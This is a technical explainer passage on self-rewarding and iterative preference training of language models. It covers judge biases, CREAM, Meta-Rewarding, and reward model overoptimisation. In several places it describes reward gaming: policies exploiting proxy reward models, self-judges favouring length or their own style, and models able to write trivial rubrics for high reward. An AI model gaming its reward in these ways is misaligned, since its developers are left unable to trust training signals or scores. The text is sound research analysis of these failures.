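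Other tests of the 8B model do show a slowdown, though it is closer to stagnation than to degradation. In the last round, its MT-Bench average fell from 5.74 to 5.66, and its Arena-Hard score also dropped slightly, as mentioned earlier. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 53.2%, 54.6%, 54.9% and then 55.0%.

### Old rejected answers and new chosen ones

To keep the two answers apart, Wang and colleagues take them from different stages of training. Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, uses 5,000 prompts in each round:

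1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt.
2. The current model scores all fourteen.
3. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, and it usually comes from the initial model once the current model has improved.
4. DPO trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs, starting from the current model.
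5. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
6. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs to produce the next round's model. The team then discards the future model.

In the first round, the current model and the initial model are identical, so there are no older answers to use. The method instead picks the worst answer from a larger pool.

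Each round of the team's method contains two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. The table shows the last round of each.

| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Self-rewarding, win rate | Temporal, win rate | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Temporal, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42% | 8.20% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
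| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91% | 33.66% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14% | 35.90% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.58% | 35.16% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved substantially on both measures. The 3B model's win rate more than doubled, but its length-controlled rate did not change, so the increase is probably due to longer answers. At 70B, the win rates differ by only 0.75 points, with standard errors of up to 1.7 points, while the length-controlled rates differ by 3.1 points. Plain self-rewarding was still adding about 3 points a round at that size, so there may have been less for the remedy to fix.

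In the version of their paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Wang and colleagues report that the strategy also helps online reinforcement learning on mathematics. All of these results come from the team that proposed the method.

### What the old answers contribute

An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B left out the future model and kept only the old rejected answers. With four DPO runs in both cases, the win rate was 29.06%, compared with 29.44% for the full method. The old rejected answers provided 9.37 of the 9.75 points gained over plain self-rewarding. On the length-controlled measure they provided 5.81 of 8.02 points, so the future model may contribute more than it appears to from the win rate alone. The team did not test the future model on its own.

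The round-by-round results of the same ablation show that convergence within pairs can't be the only reason that later rounds gain less. With old rejected answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 14.35%, 20.96%, 24.75% and 25.73%. The old answers raised the win rate throughout, but the last gain was less than 1 point, even though the initial model was still supplying poor answers to reject.

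One possible reason is that lowering the probability of old answers becomes too easy a way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss depends on logarithms of probabilities, so a small change in an unlikely answer's probability can have a large effect on the loss. Lowering a rejected answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as raising a chosen answer's from 1% to 10%. As the policy moves away from the initial model, it can keep reducing the loss by making old answers even rarer, with little effect on the answers it would now write. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

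Some of the benefit may also come from drawing more samples. If the scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of seven answers are 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of fourteen are 3.4 apart. Temporal Self-Rewarding can pick both the chosen and the rejected answer from fourteen candidates, so if the baseline drew seven, sampling alone would widen the gap by about a quarter. The paper does not include a run of plain self-rewarding with fourteen samples, which would separate the effect of using older answers from that of drawing more.

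The team also replaced the policy's own grading with Auto-J, a separate model trained to judge answers. The 6-billion-parameter version made little difference overall. With the 13-billion-parameter version, plain self-rewarding reached a win rate of 28.94%, almost as high as the full temporal method with self-grading, and its final Arena-Hard score rose from 8.8 to 13.8. A better judge appeared to help about as much as using pairs whose answers differed more.

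The final length-controlled win rate with the larger judge was 19.59%, no better than the 19.92% with self-grading. In the temporal method, the same judge raised the win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% between the two rounds, but the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. The larger judge may have been rewarding longer answers, which using old rejected answers does not prevent.

### Why one model's answers converge

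Wang and colleagues blame the shrinking gap on a loss of diversity. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) also found that the diversity of mathematical solutions fell steadily over repeated rounds, using measures of shared phrases, similarity of meaning and variety of reasoning. The decline occurred under all three training methods it compared, among both correct and incorrect solutions, though iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than repeated supervised fine-tuning. *DIVE* (2025) argues that even a single round of preference training reduces diversity and that the losses add up over repeated rounds.

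Training on a model's own output does not always have this effect, as the runs with true labels in *Mind the Gap* showed. Sampling settings and the choice of prompts can also affect how much a model's answers vary.

Less diversity shrinks the score gap in two ways: there is less difference to find, and the judge finds a smaller share of it. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the judge's scores add random noise with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If both follow normal distributions, the average true difference between the answers that the judge ranks highest and lowest is

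$$d_K\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},$$

where $d_K$ is the expected range of $K$ samples in standard deviations, about 2.7 for seven answers. With $\tau=0.5$ points, a fall in $\sigma$ from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the gap from 1.25 points to 0.20. The answers vary only three times less, but the gap is six times smaller, because the same noise now hides more of the remaining difference. A ninefold fall in score gap therefore does not require answers to become nine times more alike, and the judge need not have become worse.

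Llama 3.1 8B's best and worst samples became similar while the model could still improve a lot. After the last round, it lost about four out of five comparisons with GPT-4. This doesn't fit the case where answers converge because they are all good and a small gap is a sign of success.

*DIVE* proposes two ways to keep pairs varied: sampling more answers to each prompt and reusing answers from all earlier rounds. Sampling more answers has a drawback when the judge makes mistakes, because the rarer an accepted answer is, the more likely it is to have been accepted by mistake. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. When two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong, compared with 49% when it took five to eight attempts because all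 the early ones had failed.

### How far apart the answers should be

The best measurements of how much chosen and rejected answers must differ come from single rounds of training on other models' answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes. In an artificial test, they counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it averaged 81.1. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers with three headings lowered it to 4.4.

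In a more realistic test, similar to using old rejected answers, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the weaker 3B model, without any judge. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2. The effect is small, but its direction depends on the labels, so DPO training alone does not explain it.

To test how the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers affects training, researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on each dataset and tested it on 11 benchmarks. Performance rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

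On a scale from 1 to 5, the gap can't exceed 4 points, so the ninefold fall would leave at most 0.44. Even a loop that began with the widest possible gap would therefore end below the threshold at which gains stopped depending on the gap. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and scoring instructions. A model can also still learn something from a gap below the threshold.

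Training doesn't always improve a model, even when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. The 8B model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

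They also analysed a simple classifier, a logistic regression, that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. The quality of each is its cosine similarity to the perfect classifier: $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker one. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, they proved that the student probably improves if

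$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. The required gap grows as the student improves. At $\alpha_0=0.6$, the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ is 0.64, and at $\alpha_0=0.9$ it is 0.19, so the same difference between teachers provides less than a third of the useful signal. For most pairs of teachers in many dimensions, $s$ is close to zero. That is less reassuring for self-training, where the student writes both answers and they may share its errors.

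Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than that of the rejected ones. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance barely changed. Improving the chosen answers consistently helped, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same. This seems to contradict the ablation by Wang and colleagues, in which better results came almost entirely from worse rejected answers.

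The formula that Pan and colleagues derive for the optimal DPO policy suggests how both could be right. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As in SPIN, training changes nothing if the chosen and rejected answers have identical distributions. Suppose instead that 60% of chosen answers are strong and 40% ordinary, while a converged policy's rejected answers are 40% strong and 60% ordinary. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of a strong answer over an ordinary one by 2.25. If the rejected answers come from an older model and are 10% strong, 30% ordinary and 60% poor, the factor rises to 4.5. Making the poor answers worse would not change this factor, because no chosen answer is poor.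 Rejected answers matter when they overlap with the chosen ones, as in a converged loop, and much less once they are clearly different.

The chosen and rejected answers in real pairs are not drawn independently, and their similarity can help if the remaining difference is the one that matters. Rao and colleagues tested this in mathematics. Their method, PACE, samples two solutions to a problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of them and the correct final answer, and the model writes a corrected solution, which becomes the chosen answer. The corrected and original solutions can share most steps and differ at the error. A filter removes the final answer from each correction and keeps the correction only if its reasoning still leads the model to the right result.

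| Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.9 |
| 2 samples per problem | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 16 samples per problem | 16,241 | 20.7 |
| PACE | 6,197 | 22.2 |

PACE did better than sampling 16 solutions while using well under half as many pairs. But sampling two solutions, without any corrections, scored 21.7, and the uncertainty on both results is about 0.5 points. The experiment shows that adding closely matched pairs does no visible harm when the labels are reliable, but it is weak evidence that such pairs are better than ordinary ones.

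Similar pairs can do harm when neither answer is clearly better. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied models that learn to refuse dangerous requests and found cases in which DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers. The pairs that contributed most had very similar internal representations and were typically two refusals or two answers that complied. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores reduced the problem. A filter based on similarity alone would also discard the corrected solutions that PACE creates, so for tasks with checkable answers it makes more sense to select pairs in which only one answer is correct.

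## When the judge's own errors enter the next round

When the policy judges its own answers, a labelling mistake can carry over into later rounds. DPO trains the policy to favour the wrong answer, and that policy then judges the next round. If its judgements follow its new preferences, it will make the same mistake again by a wider margin.

The link is most direct when the judge is the policy's own implicit reward, measured from the initial model $\pi_0$:

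$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

If this reward scores a worse answer 0.2 above a better one, training treats the worse answer as the preferred one and widens the gap, say to 5. The next round judges answers by the same reward, so it ranks the pair the same way with 25 times the margin. With written grades, the link between training and judging is weaker, because training on answers changes the model's grading only as a side effect.

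### A bias that feeds itself

Suppose half of a policy's answers use bullet points, half use plain prose, and the two styles are equally good. In pairs with one answer of each style, the judge picks the bulleted one 60% of the time. Assume that a training round raises the log-odds of a bulleted answer by 2 if every label favours bullets, and that this effect scales with the difference between the shares of labels for and against bullets. With 60% for and 40% against, the log-odds rise by $2\times 0.2=0.4$.

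An outside judge that never changes adds 0.4 in every round. If the policy is the judge and its taste shifts as much as its writing, the log-odds $m_t$ that it picks the bulleted answer follow

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+2\,\big(2\sigma(m_t)-1\big).$$

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside judge picks bullets | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Policy writes bullets | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 83% |
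| Self-judging policy picks bullets | 60% | 69% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Policy writes bullets | 50% | 60% | 76% | 92% | 99% |

The fixed bias accumulates in the policy at a steady rate, while the self-judging bias accumulates faster and faster. In both cases the answers are no better than before.

A fixed judge that picks at random between the two styles does much less harm. With 1,000 such pairs, chance typically moves the log-odds by about 0.06 in a round, or less than 2 percentage points, and later rounds are as likely to reverse the shift as to extend it. But in a self-judging loop, the shift also changes the judge, so random errors no longer average out. Under the same equation, a small shift toward bullets roughly doubles each round, and five rounds later the judge picks bullets 87% of the time.

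### How CREAM compares successive judges

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to stop this kind of accumulation, which they trace to overconfident labels. When two answers are about equally good, the loop still has to label one as better, and DPO trains the model as if that near-arbitrary choice were certain. That model then judges the next round, so the effects of the choice carry over.

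The paper describes a loop that alternates between labeling each pair the way the current model already prefers and training on those labels. It proves that neither step can raise the training loss, so the loss converges. This guarantee holds whether or not the labels are correct, because labels that match the model's existing preferences always produce a low loss. The proof also doesn't account for the new answers drawn each round, which change the loss.

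To find doubtful labels, CREAM asks whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers the same way:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model ranks them by implicit reward, and so does the previous round's model.
3. For each prompt, Kendall's $\tau$ compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
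4. The average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts gives a single *consistency rate* $C$, which is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order.
5. The current model's best and worst answers form the preference pair, and training mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal L=C\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w).$$

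The reversed term stops training from increasing the implicit-reward margin on each pair beyond $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is about 1.0 for $C=0.73$ and 2.4 for $C=0.92$. Random label errors set the same kind of limit for similar pairs as a group, but CREAM applies it to each pair individually.

### Results with and without the correction

Wang, He and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Llama 2, each on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples. The loop's prompts, about 21,000, came from Open Assistant and the training questions of five benchmarks: two sets of science questions from ARC, OpenBookQA, SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K. The table shows average accuracy on the test questions of those benchmarks. The plain loop also uses implicit rewards, but without the correction.

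| Average accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B, plain | 55.41 | 54.88 | 49.33 | – | – | – |
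| Llama 2 13B, CREAM | 55.41 | 56.11 | 57.46 | – | – | – |

All three models degraded under the plain loop. Llama 3's average score fell 12.4 points between the first and fifth rounds, and its GSM8K score fell from 78.0% to 59.3%. With CREAM, its average peaked in the third round and then fell by less than a point.

Whether CREAM works because it compares rankings is less clear. In one ablation, the team replaced the measured consistency rate with a constant chosen by trial. After two rounds, Llama 2 7B scored 49.95 with the constant and 50.51 with the measured rate, against 40.08 for the plain loop, so nearly all of the gain came from softening the labels. The comparison mattered more for Llama 3, which scored 81.29 with the constant and 83.37 with the measured rate.

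Another variant gave each prompt its own consistency rate, so that training relied more on clear rankings than on doubtful ones. Llama 3's score after two rounds fell from 83.37 to 82.24, although the change should have helped if CREAM worked by identifying bad labels. The team points out that averaging over the whole dataset gives a less noisy estimate, which is plausible when each prompt has only five answers to rank. But a single rate for the whole round mainly controls how strongly the model trains on all the labels, and it can't separate good ones from bad ones.

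The team also tried written grades with Llama 3. Accuracy fell from 80.24 to 77.62 in the first round and 77.17 in the second, a worse result than with implicit rewards. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had reported steady gains in win rate using written grades with a model of the same size. The two results don't directly conflict, because that model was first trained on grading examples and then averaged eleven grades per answer, and because win rate is a different measure from benchmark accuracy.

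### When agreement is evidence

In the plain Llama 3 loop, successive judges put only 39% of answer pairs in the same order after the first round and 46% after the second. Two judges ranking at random would agree on 50%. They picked the same best and worst answers on 3% and then 12% of prompts, where chance would give 5%. This looks less like one bias growing more confident than like a judge that keeps changing its mind. With CREAM, the agreement rates were 73% and 92%. (An appendix gives 39% for CREAM's first comparison as well. That is probably the plain loop's figure, since a consistency rate below 50% would train the model towards the rejected answers.)

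If one answer in a pair really is better, then when two judges order the pair differently, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed $1-D/2$. The plain loop's first two judges disagreed on 61% of pairs, so their average accuracy was at most 69.5%.

Agreement proves much less, because both judges may be wrong. If both have accuracy $a$, the share of correct labels among the pairs they agree on is

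$$\frac{a-D/2}{1-D}.$$

Two judges that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pairs if their errors were independent, and 84% of those shared labels would be correct. If they agreed on 92% of pairs instead, only 72% of the shared labels would be correct, hardly better than one judge alone. CREAM's judges seem to have been close to the second case. Wang, He and colleagues report ranking accuracy of no more than 70%, but they measured accuracy and consistency on different pairs, so the comparison is approximate.

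Two judges should agree often when one is a slightly updated copy of the other. A very small learning rate would bring agreement close to 100% without making either judge more accurate. CREAM's agreement stayed between 81% and 89% over the last three comparisons, while accuracy fell from 83.65 to 82.73. Such a small decline may be noise, but the high agreement gives no reason to rule out a shared bias.

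Agreement between judges is better evidence when their errors have different causes, for example because the judges come from different model families or learned from different data. The team tested a weak form of this by training three copies of Llama 3 with different learning rates and averaging their rewards. After two rounds, this scored 81.34, compared with 80.71 for the plain loop. The copies had the same starting model and training data, so they probably shared many of their errors.

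### Training the judge on its own judgements

Another approach improves the judge as the loop runs. In July 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gave the same model a third role, a *meta-judge* that compares the model's own written judgements. For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose eleven grades vary most. The meta-judge reads pairs of judgements of that answer, in both orders, and decides which follows the grading instructions more accurately. A rating system like the one used in chess turns these comparisons into scores, and the best and worst judgements become a preference pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

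The method also limits length when it selects answers. If a prompt's average grades run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min},$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one within the same distance of the bottom. With grades from 3 to 5 and $\rho=0.1$, any answer above 4.8 counts as good enough to be chosen. In the last round of the self-rewarding baseline, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate fell from 36.11% to 31.95%, but the length-controlled rate rose from 34.68% to 35.83%.

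Meta-Rewarding's length-controlled win rate rose over four rounds from 25.47% to 27.85%, 32.66%, 35.45% and 39.44%. The self-rewarding baseline ended at 35.49%, and the paper attributes the difference to judge training. The timing makes this less certain, because the judge trained only in the first two rounds and the lead after the third was just 0.58 points. Most of the final lead appeared in the fourth round, when the two runs also used different length settings ($\rho=0.4$ for Meta-Rewarding and 0.1 for the baseline).

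The judge did not keep improving. The team measured the judge's agreement with human rankings on 190 Open Assistant prompts. They also had it pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama 3 model, and checked whether GPT-4 agreed. The second test is close to pair accuracy, except that the answers stay the same from round to round.

| Judge's agreement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
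|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| With people, Self-Rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| With GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| With GPT-4, Self-Rewarding | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and then returned to its starting level. The team suggests that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from human ones. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose slightly, but the baseline, which had no judge training, had caught up by the last round. Differences of a few points may be noise in samples this small. Still, the win rate rose by almost 7 points over the last two rounds with a judge that agreed with people about 63% of the time, so a loop can keep improving without a better judge.

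A meta-judge's preferences can quickly reinforce themselves during training. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge initially favoured the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it favoured the judgement it read first also rose, from 48% to 88%, even though the method showed each pair in both orders and reweighted the results. The judge learned from these choices, and over two rounds its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The paper lists score saturation and the remaining position bias among its main limitations.

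### Self-preference and length

The meta-judge's bias toward high scores arose during training, but model judges also start with biases. One is *self-preference*, a tendency to rate their own answers above those of other models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reviews several studies that found it, including one in which models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more.

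Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.2 and another model's answers 7.4. If trusted outside judgements give the judge's answers 8.0, the judge has overrated itself by 0.2, not by the full 0.8 between the two averages. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) bases its measure, the DBG score, on the gap between the judge's scores for its own answers and outside judgements of them. It also identifies answer style and the judge's post-training data as factors that affect the bias and can help to reduce it.

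In the basic self-rewarding loop, self-preference has no direct effect, because the same policy writes both answers. The judge could still favour the answer that sounds most typical of the model, which would reduce diversity. Self-preference is a greater risk in loops that mix answers from different models. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, for instance, the current model scores its own answers alongside those of the initial model. A judge that preferred its own style would pick the current answers as chosen and the old ones as rejected. Under this method, an accurate judge should do the same, so it would take an outside evaluator to tell the two apart.

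Length bias can arise even when all the answers come from one policy, because those answers vary in length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* found that the meta-judge, which evaluates judgements, also preferred longer ones, so the team had to discard preference pairs in which the chosen judgement was too long. Otherwise the judge would probably have learned to write ever longer justifications.

### Tying the judge to outside checks

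None of these methods gives the judge new information about which answers are correct. The CREAM experiments include a loop that does, using the benchmarks' answer labels and a separate reward model, InternLM2. With this better signal, Llama 2 7B's average rose from 49.35 to 58.86 and then 59.35, while in the plain loop it fell to 40.08. This is strong evidence that bad labels caused the decline in Llama 2. The benefit for Llama 3 was smaller and less stable. Its average rose from 80.24 to 83.09, then fell to 82.12, mostly because its GSM8K score dropped by almost 5 points.

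The team also tried a lighter use of the outside signal, in which the policy still labelled its own pairs but the consistency rate compared its rankings with the outside judge's instead of the previous model's. After one round, this raised Llama 2 7B's average from 48.83 to 50.16 and made almost no difference to Llama 3 (81.58 against 81.72). Comparing rankings with an outside judge seems to have helped most where the model's own judgement was poor.

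Labels of this kind exist only for tasks with known answers. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks both with and without known answers. Programs check its answers in areas such as mathematics and competitive programming. For tasks such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic, which the Kimi team calls a "self-judging mechanism". According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, the critic compares pairs of answers against a written list of criteria, or *rubric*, and the design includes "closed-loop refinement".

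Checkable tasks can correct a critic because a program can detect when the critic has preferred a wrong solution to a right one. Training on such cases gives the critic information that doesn't come from its own judgments. K2's headline results, such as 65.8% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, measure the whole system, so they don't show whether a critic that becomes more accurate in mathematics also becomes a better judge of essays.

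Several methods apply outside checks to the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits each rubric into criteria that a program can check, such as whether the answer gives the right time, and criteria that need a language model. This leaves the language model fewer decisions to get wrong. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes its own rubric before it answers, so it could earn a high reward by writing trivial criteria. The method therefore also scores the answer against an outside "golden" rubric. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the outside rubric counts, and at $\alpha=0$ the model trains only against its own criteria.

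A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason, as Lai and colleagues found with RRM-32B. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a judge using human critiques and uses a frozen model to check the judge's written reasoning. It removes the judge's final choice before the check, so a correct verdict can't make up for poor reasoning.

Revising the criteria is also risky, because a revision that fits the latest examples may worsen judgements on earlier ones. When *MetaRubric* (2026) revises a rubric, it tests the change against reference judgements on held-out cases. The model that supplies those judgements sees neither the proposed revision nor the training reward. *Reward Engine* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, tests the reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the new version still handles the accumulated past cases, and freezes the reward while it is in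 use.

Freezing a judge stops its bias from growing, but the policy still drifts towards answers the judge scores highly. A frozen judge therefore needs testing on the policy's newer answers.

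## Outside reward models over several rounds

As the policy moves away from the answers a separate reward model learned from, the reward model can become less accurate while its scores keep rising. If training continues long enough, true quality can fall as the score rises. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard description of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They simulated human judges, who would have cost too much, with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

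They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new policy's answers, measured in nats. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, true quality relative to the starting policy followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, different for each method. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero $e\approx2.7$ times further out.

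For illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. Suppose a loop with a frozen reward model moves the policy 3 units further each round, and the reward model's score rises by 1.2 per unit.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| KL, nats | 0 | 9 | 36 | 81 | 144 |
| Reward model's score | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| True quality | 0 | 1.68 | 1.70 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

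Nearly all the improvement comes in the first round. Performance stagnates in the second, and the next two rounds undo the gain. The reward model's score rises by the same amount every round, so it can't be used to detect the stall or the decline.

The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best achievable quality from 1.79 to 3.09. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

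Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which matter most here. One is noise. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers partly picks lucky ones, and only a share

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of any increase in score is real. With equal variances, half of it is. But noise of this kind only slows the improvement and can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model has seen. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

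A KL penalty did not solve the problem in their setup. It let the policy reach a higher reward-model score at a given KL distance but did not improve true quality there, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

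DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, yet it shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

### What a fixed set of comparisons can support

A frozen reward model contains only what its training comparisons taught it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy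 can improve average quality by more than

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt and the reward model learned from 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4 and the limit is $3.6s$. A KL budget above 6.4 nats does not raise the limit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only about 5%.

To test the predicted formula, the team treated the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality. It fit better than formulas in which quality grows linearly or with the square root of the number of comparisons.

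The bound limits what the best possible policy can achieve, so it levels off and does not describe the decline that follows careless optimisation. The 6.4 nats figure is not a stopping point for a DPO loop, because the experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a related reweighting method, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. The theory also assumes that the comparison pairs are fixed without knowledge of the rewards, but in a loop that labels each new policy's answers, the pairs depend partly on earlier labels.

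### A new reward model for each round

The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model before each round. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up across $k$ equal rounds, each round contributes $\frac dk\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\big)$, so the total is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

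In the example above, true quality would rise by about the same amount each round, to 1.68, 3.36, 5.05 and 6.73, instead of falling back to 0.07. This prediction is optimistic, and the team listed its assumptions as something to test.

AI developers were already using the approach. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes repeatedly collecting new human preferences and retraining the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit that paper with introducing the method to address reward models that were unreliable at high scores because they had been trained on too few good answers. Kimi K2's critic is a more recent example of a similar method, but much of its new information comes from programs that check answers.

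Wolf and colleagues then studied such a loop under controlled conditions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. One round went like this:

1. The current policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The 7-billion-parameter model marked the better answer in each pair.
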